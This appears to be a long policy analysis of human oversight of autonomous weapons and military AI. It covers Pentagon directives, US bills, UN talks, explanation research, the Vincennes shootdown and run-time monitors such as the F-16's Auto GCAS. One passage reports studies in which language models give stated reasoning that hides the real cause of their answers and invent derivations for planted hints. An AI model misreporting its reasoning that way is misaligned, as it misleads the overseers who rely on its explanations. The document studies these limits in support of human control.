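There is little evidence on how carefully the Pentagon follows its own AI policies, and what exists is not encouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The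 tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, though the directive requires weapons to follow the strategy built on them.

The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and an official's not knowing about monitoring does not mean there will be none. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the strategy's 64 actions were still incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

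### New doctrine and a presidential deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on targeting, the procedures by which US forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the public knows of it through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees a change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, people would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

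The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It says decisions made with AI need unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It also leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. The passage on AI initiative is in a chapter about the future, so it probably doesn't change how a staff approves a strike today. But doctrine shapes what the armed forces train for and buy, and a monitor who has to stop an attack needs a faster and clearer display than an approver who can wait.

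A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which the directive would allow to change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, used the directive's looser standard of "appropriate human judgment" when he restated the policy in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He also said that the military still develops targets more from intelligence reports and satellite images than with AI. He declined to discuss a US strike in Iran in February that hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people. An AI targeting system played some part in planning the strike, but the US has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether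 the error began in software or whether anyone had a chance to cancel the strike.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new directive is known to have followed. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

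The memorandum gives some hints about the replacement. It requires AI for national security to be "controllable", meaning people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This covers diagnostics and correction, and presumably halting, if stopping a system counts as correcting it. AI must also be "steerable", meaning someone can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, which resembles the later SYNTHComm idea of building intent into software. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software could pass authority along the chain but not be a link in it.

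The White House also wants to prevent companies and adversaries from disabling or degrading AI systems that US forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes this as no "kill switches" for vendors and connects it with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop a contractual ban on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons. No commander wants a supplier to be able to switch off a weapon in mid-battle, but the rule also means that a supplier's engineer who discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the armed forces, not stop the weapon. In SYNTHComm's scheme, system architects share oversight with commanders and supervisors, but under this rule an architect outside government would have no power to halt a mission. That architect would need a fast way to warn someone who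 has that power, and the memorandum does not provide one.

### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law, where the Pentagon could not change them by itself. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would require personnel to monitor deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently. Human operators would have to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". This goes further than the directive's "governable" principle, which an automatic cutoff with no human involvement could arguably satisfy. The word "illegal" also matters because a weapon can do what its designers intended and still be about to break the law.

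The bill is weaker than the directive in one place. The directive requires a weapon to be designed to stay within limits of time and area, and to terminate the engagement or seek operator input if it cannot do so in practice. The bill joins these requirements with "or", so a weapon must terminate or seek input only if it is *not* designed to stay within the limits. Read literally, the bill would not require a munition with a well-designed time limit to have a fallback in case its clock fails, which is when a fallback is most useful. This may be a drafting error.

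The bill also contains an exemption for weapons that no human continuously monitors. To use it, the defense secretary must first review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, then notify the congressional defense committees, any of which can object within 30 days. An exempted weapon needs neither monitoring nor a means of human intervention. This is defensible, because if an unsupervised interceptor makes fewer mistakes than a supervised one, requiring a supervisor would lead to more deaths. But the finding depends on tests, and war may present conditions that the tests did not include. A means of intervention would be useful then, even if nobody normally used it. The bill's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to exempted weapons.

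A Senate panel has also approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their passage through the full Congress as uncertain. The House version is less detailed and instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account. The department would then write any halt requirement itself.

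### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities for all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

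The proposed command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on whether creating it requires a new law. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can establish it under existing law as long as he notifies Congress, though the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The second account is more detailed and cites the relevant section of the US Code. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander.

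The one-sentence mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. It does not mention diagnostics or the power to halt, but the command could still have a large effect on both. Because it buys weapons for every service, it could require a standard abort signal or warning format. A crew that took over another unit's munition in flight would then know how to abort the strike.

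The Senate's defence bill provides for a similar command, which would have its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review. That creates a risk, because an organisation under orders to field weapons fast would help to judge whether their cutoffs work. The current directive puts the standards for such tests under the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, and it would be wise to keep that office's role if the new command goes ahead.

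### British policy

The UK, unlike the US, has ratified Additional Protocol I. Its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet that requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. British policy is therefore closer to American policy than the treaty difference suggests, since a person who sets the limits and then has no further contact with the weapon might satisfy either.

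The two governments differ more in what they rule out. The UK declares that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, while US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The British promise depends on what "fully autonomous" means. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* reports that in 2011 the Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". The paper argues that no state is likely to want weapons like that. If the promise covers only such systems, the UK gives up very little by making it, and it would not rule out a munition like the Harpy, which cannot understand intent.

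### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Most of the discussion takes place in a group of governmental experts. The group's final report of September 2026 sets out "elements for an instrument", which campaigners hoped would be the basis for a protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). That account does not give the elements' wording on human control or intervention. In an earlier report, from 2023, the group agreed that, where necessary, states should limit the targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. People put these measures in place before the weapon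 starts its search, and an army could adopt all of them without keeping an abort button.

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons, including the UN secretary-general and the ICRC, wanted it to open treaty negotiations at once. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year negotiating mandate. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had passed a resolution in which, by the ICRC's count, 163 states called for negotiations. The supporters' main argument is that once armies have built their plans around these weapons, they will be far less willing to give any of them up. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

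Opponents argue that existing law is enough, as Russia has long done, or that a treaty is the wrong instrument. The United States told the group in 2021 that it preferred a non-binding code of conduct. Some commentators also doubt that states can regulate what they cannot define. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's categories, depending on the mode in which they operate. The Patriot missile described in the first section is one example. This makes it difficult to ban a class of weapons but is much less of a problem for rules about use, because states could forbid auto-fire near civilians without first agreeing whether a Patriot is an autonomous weapon.

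The argument that existing law is enough has some force where a person can still cancel an attack, because Article 57(2)(b) already sets out when they must do so. It is much weaker for weapons that nobody can contact after launch, where lawyers disagree about whether the article requires anything. A treaty that required a means of intervention, or a short time limit where there is none, would settle that disagreement. It would also rule out weapons that some armies want because they keep working when the enemy jams the link, which may explain some of the resistance to such a treaty.

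The conference ended in a compromise. According to Anews, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to start negotiating one. The CCW works by consensus, so even one opposing state can hold up a binding text.

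The experts' two years will end in late 2028, when the Autonomous Warfare Command should have been operating for about a year. The US Army plans to be fielding autonomous artillery and missiles faster by fiscal year 2028, which ends that September.

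## Can a commander see why the system is acting?

Annett and Giordano want commanders to see a system's decision path, and the Pentagon's directive calls for feedback on the system's status. Both are called transparency, as are the records that investigators read after the event. A weapon can provide one of these without the others, and some help much more than others in stopping an attack.

### Logs, status displays and explanations

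People read a log, such as the archive in SYNTHComm, after the attack it records, so it cannot help them halt that attack. It may still help them prevent the next one. For example, if staff find in the morning's log that the software has been labelling cranes as launchers, they can withdraw the afternoon's targets.

A status display shows what the system is doing now, such as what a munition has locked on to. It is the most dependable aid for deciding when to halt a mission, because an operator can act on a problem without knowing its cause. If she sees the crosshairs on a school bus, she can call off the attack.

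An explanation gives the reasons for a choice of target or action. It matters most when the picture looks normal but the system's reasoning is wrong. For example, the software may have marked an ordinary truck as a launcher because of a three-hour-old phone signal, which no status display would reveal. But an explanation supports a halt only if it is true, someone reads it in time, and that person can tell from it that the system is wrong. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system add complexity, which can compromise human control.

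### A decision path for one strike

For the truck with the rocket launcher, a usable decision path might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Entry | What the screen shows | What the commander can question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs and their age | Drone video, 40 seconds old; phone signal, 3 hours old | Does the signal still belong to this truck? |
| Classification and confidence | Rocket launcher, 0.81; in tests, labels with this score were right 70% of the time | Is that good enough for this street? |
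| Alternatives rejected | Mobile crane, 0.14; fuel tanker, 0.05; 37 other vehicles ranked lower | Would a second look from another angle rule out the crane? |
| Limits checked | Inside the area; 18 of 30 minutes left; no civilians in the last frame; yard behind the wall not visible | What is in the yard? |
| Approvals | Analyst confirmed the label at 14:02 from one frame; commander's decision pending | Has anyone watched the video? |

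Most of these entries are plain records that the software can copy from its own files, such as the age of an image or the name of an approver, so nobody has to interpret a neural network to get them. If engineers later discover that a phone signal was wrong, the staff can also search the stored paths for every approval that relied on it.

Many classifiers produce confidence scores by dividing a total of 1 among the labels they know, so 0.81 is a share of that total and need not mean that the label is right 81% of the time. The example therefore gives a test result beside the score. The list of alternatives is also limited to the labels the designers included. If they left out cranes, the screen will offer a tanker and a bus as alternatives but never a crane.

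None of the entries explains why the network gave "launcher" 0.81. That takes a different kind of tool, and a less reliable one.

### Why an explanation can be wrong

A neural network labels an image using a very large number of numerical weights. These are set during training, and no person can read them as reasons. Engineers therefore use post-hoc methods, which probe the trained network and build a simpler account of what it does. One method covers parts of the image in turn and measures how far the network's score for "launcher" falls. A heat map then shows the parts that cause the largest falls as bright patches.

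A simplified explanation can leave out features that affected the decision. Suppose the network gives a high score for "launcher" whenever the image contains either a long tube or a set of stabilising legs. A mobile crane has stabilising legs and a boom that the network may treat as a tube. If the explanation method covers only one of these features at a time, the score stays high because the other is still visible. The heat map will then show both as unimportant, although together they produced the whole score. A method that covered both at once would produce a different map of the same decision. Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image affected the score, so a bright patch on the boom would not show whether the object is a crane or a launcher.

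Language models can write out their reasoning in words, known as chain of thought. This seems to offer something better, but the reasoning often omits what drove the answer, according to a survey of the research, *Opening the Black Box* (2026). In some of the experiments it reviews, reordering multiple-choice options changed the models' answers, and the models still gave logical-sounding reasons that hid the true cause. When researchers planted the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, models often invented a derivation that led to it and did not acknowledge the hint. In a targeting cell, a line in the file such as "brigade believes this is a launcher" could have the same effect. The model might rank the truck first and justify the ranking by the shape of its superstructure.

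Training helps to explain this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training judges a chain of thought by whether the answer is right, and a model can reach the right answer without following the reasoning it wrote down. The paper raises the same objection to natural language autoencoders, which describe a network's internal state in words. They are judged by whether that state can be reconstructed from the description, which can be possible even when the description isn't a faithful account.

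Some researchers think the case against stated reasoning has gone too far. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that a chain of thought can carry a hint's influence to the answer even if it never mentions the hint. On this view the text is incomplete but still helps produce the answer, which gives engineers a good reason to keep studying it. The finding helps a commander less, because the text on her screen still leaves out a cause of the system's action.

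In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal computation into words at each step of its written reasoning. A classifier then uses features of that account to find where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful to the computation. The method needs access to the model's layers, which a force that rents its model from a supplier may not have. For now, an operator does best to treat stated reasons as pointers to evidence, for example by opening any image the text cites.

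### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation cannot help a commander halt a mission unless it changes what people do. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) suggests that researchers rarely check whether explanations do so. Some of the most relevant tests come from a series of Australian experiments on supervising uncrewed vehicles.

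In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each worked through 200 missions, with 25 seconds in each to choose between two vehicles. Software recommended one of the two and was wrong a quarter of the time. A basic display showed how the software weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display also showed how it had calculated each score and which conditions it had included, which made its mistakes visible. For example, if the software had left out rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's chart.

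With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and found the work easier. The effect on accepting correct advice had a partial eta squared of 0.34. This statistic measures the share of variation in results associated with the change of display, after setting aside other effects, and 0.14 is conventionally considered large. But participants rejected wrong advice no more often, and their overall tendency to agree with the software grew, with a partial eta squared of 0.18. If the same held for targeting, the fuller display would lead to more strikes on real launchers but no fewer on cranes.

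The experiment also found that telling people how confident the software was made no difference overall. When the software was only "somewhat" confident, participants rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice.

A later experiment found less benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave 73 students a similar task with software that was right 80% of the time, then ran a second study. The fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When participants could choose the display for each mission, they chose the fuller one 41% of the time. They did not choose it more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. This is a bad sign for designs that keep the decision path behind a button and rely on operators to open it when lives are at stake.

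The null result does not cancel the earlier ones, because fuller displays improved accuracy when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their studies of this task. But they also note that, in earlier research, transparency did not appear to offset the harm done by time pressure or a second task. An attack usually involves both. Telling people to be careful may not help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust did not match the software's performance were told to take their time and check the display, and their accuracy did not improve.

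One reason may be that people don't read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) began as a study of how the presentation of explanations affects trust, but the researchers realised they had wrongly assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail. Another reason may be that many explanations tell people what they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews but added little when people judged the sentiment of a review, which most readers can do unaided. For the truck, this suggests showing the operator the age of the phone signal rather than a heat map of a picture they can already see.

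The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and none of them had to stop a weapon. Studies of experts in nuclear control rooms and ship navigation have generally found that transparency improves performance, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Trained crews might do better than students, though they can also perform worse than their equipment, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

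### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly from take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

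The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the code indicator did not automatically follow the selected aircraft and was still reading signals from around the airfield. The code may well have come from a military plane on the ground. In the last minute before the launch, another sailor began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

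| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported | Why the data did not correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Only Mode III-6760, a type of code any aircraft can send | Mode II-1100, "F-14" | The false code appeared on a separate indicator; someone then added "F-14" to the track on the large screen |
| Altitude | Steady climb, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending | The large screens could not show live altitude, and the captain's adviser did not check his own console |
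| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from the centre | Off its route and moving to attack | A large screen drew the airway as a single line |

The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat. His own screen showed the gunboats, and he relied on an experienced officer beside him for the air picture. That officer passed on the reports of a descent as fact. A glance at the readout in front of him would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Another officer noticed the climb, jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain acknowledged him by raising a hand.

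The investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how so many people could have misread working instruments. The two experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the crew, once sure that the aircraft was an F-14, could discard data that did not fit. This is close to automation bias, except that the crew deferred to one another and ignored the machine.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone, and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the first false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and a climbing aircraft at that height could still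 have attacked. He also thought the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label.

Crist's view seems more likely, though Crowe was right that altitude cannot identify an aircraft, and Aegis was never meant to identify one. Fogarty's report calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft means no harm. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the same aircraft to be no threat, though he had other reasons too, and the plane wasn't flying straight at his ship.

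The crew needed to see the altitude beside the label it contradicted, not a better explanation of how Aegis worked. U.S. Department of Defense investigators recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the code indicator follow the selected aircraft. A decision path could likewise put the strongest evidence against a label next to that label.

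### The value of a record nobody read in time

The data tapes corrected the official story after the airliner had been shot down. Crowe had first announced that the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry found all of this to be wrong. Without the tapes, investigators would have been left with several sailors' sincere recollections of an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that altitude as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

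The record also revealed a problem the Navy could fix. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays. With a neural network, a log lets engineers run experiments that no operator has time for. They can run the same version of the network on the stored image, cover the crane's boom and legs separately and then together, and find that either the boom or the legs alone is enough for the network to output "launcher". They can do this only if the log contains the original image and identifies the exact software version, neither of which a stored explanation can replace.

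Accountability is harder to achieve, because a log can show what happened without anyone being held responsible for it. No one on the *Vincennes* faced disciplinary action. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false reports, but Carlucci ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

The Aegis log recorded the button presses of many operators, but investigators could not recover the most important console actions, those of the captain, his air-defence adviser and the officer who directed the ship's tactics. They had to rely on memory for what those three had looked at, though the inquiry had already found the crew's memories unreliable. A log for a human-machine team should therefore also record what each person with the power to approve or halt an attack had on screen, and when.

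## Can errors be detected before they do harm?

Annett and Giordano call for predictive error detection, which warns of an error before it takes effect, but they do not describe how to build it. Engineers have four main methods. They can check that each component works, compare sensors or models that should agree, measure how closely an input resembles the training data, and calculate whether the system is about to cross a limit. The last method already saves fighter pilots' lives. None of the four reliably detects the error when a recognition program labels a crane as a launcher with high confidence.

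### Faulty parts

The simplest warnings come from monitoring the hardware. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two common software checks. One raises an alarm when a component stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, and the other tests whether readings fall within a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead camera or a loose cable, but they miss damage that no sensor measures and readings that are wrong but plausible.

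Two crashes of American F-16s show both gaps. In December 2025 a jet from the Thunderbirds display team lost thrust over California because two compressor blades had cracked and broken off. It had flown the day before with no reported fault. Mechanics could not easily inspect that part of the engine without removing the engine from the aircraft, and they normally opened the core only when a component was due for overhaul, according to Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026). In the other crash, off South Korea, the pilot's horizon indicator stopped working, and a display correctly showed "FAIL". The pilot then switched to a backup instrument, which was also faulty but kept giving readings, according to Defense News' *Here’s what caused an Air Force F-16 jet crash off South Korea* (2024).

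### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

If two instruments that measure the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which, and sometimes both are. In May 2023 an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. The pilot tried several times to find the horizon by comparing the main and standby displays, but both were giving false data, and the pilot ejected at 710 feet. The same fault had disabled the jet's navigation system and its automatic protection against hitting the ground, and no warning messages appeared, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). A third horizon display would have allowed a majority vote, but would have helped only if it had its own power supply.

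Recognition software has the same weakness. Engineers can train several networks and raise an alarm when their labels differ, which catches many borderline images. But networks trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes. If those photographs included no cranes with lowered booms, three networks may all label such a crane a "launcher", and their agreement will look like confirmation. A heat camera or a second view from the ground is a better check because it adds evidence that the first image lacked.

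The third method looks for inputs unlike the training data. A recognition network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and images it treats as similar get similar lists. A detector can measure how far a new image's list lies from those of the training images and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit that engineers must choose. If they set the limit so that 95 percent of ordinary test images fall within it, the detector will falsely flag the other 5 percent.

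Such a detector can catch a vehicle type that the designers left out, or a street under snow when all the training pictures came from summer. It can also flag a real launcher that the system has identified correctly, just because the camouflage net over it is a new kind. Missing a misread image because it looks familiar is worse. A crane with its legs out and its boom down may produce numbers very close to those of real launchers, so the detector does not flag it. A good decoy can escape detection in the same way, because the enemy built it to look like the launchers in photographs.

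Every internal check can therefore miss the mistake about the crane. The hardware works, the networks give the same answer, the image looks familiar and the confidence score is high. Only evidence from outside the software will expose it, such as a view from another angle or an analyst's knowledge that there is a building site on that street.

### Run-time assurance

The fourth method, run-time assurance, checks whether the software's next action would take the system past a limit and, if so, blocks it. It does not check whether the software's reasoning is right. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify operates the system, with a simpler, carefully built one as backup. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the designer first defines a safe region, the conditions in which nothing unacceptable happens, and within it a smaller recovery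 region, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe.

Take a small drone that must stay inside a search area. A neural network flies it, and the backup controller can do nothing but brake and hover. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The neural network proposes a command, such as "continue north at 20 metres per second".
2. The monitor calculates where that command would put the drone by the next check.
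3. It tests whether the drone could still stop inside the boundary from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup controller brakes.
5. The network gets control back when the danger has passed or, in stricter designs, when a person has looked into the problem.

The third step is a short calculation. A drone flying at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If d is the distance to the boundary, the drone is in the recovery region as long as

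v² ≤ 2ad.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 50 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from the boundary at that speed, it has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one, so the monitor must act earlier. A monitor that checked only once a second would have to block the command at 65 metres, because after another second of flight the drone would be 45 metres from the boundary and unable to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues use the same calculation for a car approaching a wall.

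The advantage is that engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the backup work, however complicated or bad the network is. They need not repeat the proof each time someone retrains the network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove in advance that the backup works. The backup may itself be a neural network, because checks during operation replace the proof. In one case study, controllers for groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, and the method still prevented collisions.

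The guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate. If a tailwind lengthens the stopping distance, or the speed sensor reads low, the drone can cross the boundary even though the monitor worked as designed. Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden area. Similarly, a munition that turned away from a school bus could leave its permitted area, so its designers would have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

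### The collision system on the F-16

The best-tested example of run-time assurance in military use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who can fly a sound aircraft into the ground after blacking out in a hard turn, losing track of which way is up, or becoming too absorbed in a task. According to Air Force statistics quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

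The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Air Force Reserve Command. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the jet is clear. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

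In May 2016 an automatic recovery system saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude", and the instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. The student was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the third call, the system rolled the jet level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The warnings were all correct, but the student survived because the system could also take control of the jet.

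The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which puts the system's purpose last, proved critical to its acceptance. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, choose a lower level of protection for low flying, or switch the system off. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. It also stays inactive whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed, because false navigation data might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

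To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds, so the system acts when a recovery begun 1.5 seconds later would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system hardly ever interrupts one. In a dive like the student's, the aircraft covers more than 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds.

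Published counts of saves differ, probably because they date from different years. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) once counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these fatal crashes. A count of saves cannot confirm that, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, saving a dozen aircraft is a strong record for a software update, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service continues to extend the system.

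### Why terrain is easier than targeting

A monitor that took over a weapon just before an unlawful strike would be useful, but harder to build than this one, which prevents collisions with the ground. The designers of the collision monitor could write the limit as an inequality using the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, a map, and the laws of flight, all of which they could measure or calculate. Terrain, unlike many military targets, doesn't move or disguise itself. The monitor also doesn't need to establish why the pilot is diving, because no mission requires flying into the ground.

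A monitor cannot check whether a truck is a lawful target by applying a simple rule. The answer depends on what the vehicle is, who is using it and for what purpose, and how many civilians are nearby compared with what the attack would gain. Even to identify the vehicle, the monitor would need its own recognition program to tell launchers from cranes. It would then be about as complex as the software it was checking, and likely to make the same mistakes. The safety argument for run-time assurance depends on the monitor being simpler than that software.

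A munition also has no single safe fallback, like an aircraft's "wings level and climb", that works throughout its flight. While it is circling, the backup controller can keep it circling, at least until the fuel runs low. Once it dives, a monitor would have to act before the point of no return, perhaps with a less clear picture.

Designers can still use run-time assurance for limits that they can express in coordinates and times, such as those the Pentagon's directive already requires. A monitor can also enforce a distance from places on a no-strike list. If the list gives a hospital's position and a minimum distance of 500 metres, the rule is that

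distance from aim point to hospital − 500 metres ≥ 0,

which is as easy to check as the distance between two aircraft. This would prevent some terrible mistakes, and it would work even if the recognition program had labelled the hospital as a barracks. It would do nothing for a field hospital that opened yesterday and is not on the list.

The override also needs rethinking, because an F-16 pilot who interrupts a recovery mainly risks their own life and aircraft, whereas a weapons operator who overrode a monitor would be risking other people's lives. A force could reasonably let operators overrule the monitor to halt an attack, but not to continue one that the monitor had blocked.

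The Air Force is now testing automatic protection against a moving threat. In late 2025 an experimental F-16 derivative, the X-62A, received a simulated warning of an approaching missile and evaded it without any action from the pilot, Defense One (2026) reports. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* likens the project to Auto GCAS. Because there was no real missile, the flight tested the response more than the detection. Bailey's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that a related programme on the same aircraft has tested "enhanced autonomy safety rules" together with an autonomous agent from an outside supplier. That is closer to the arrangement a mixed force would need, in which one organisation's rules restrain another's software. But evading a missile is still a geometric problem, and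 it does not require the aircraft to judge whom it may lawfully harm.

### Fifty-five alarms, five of them real

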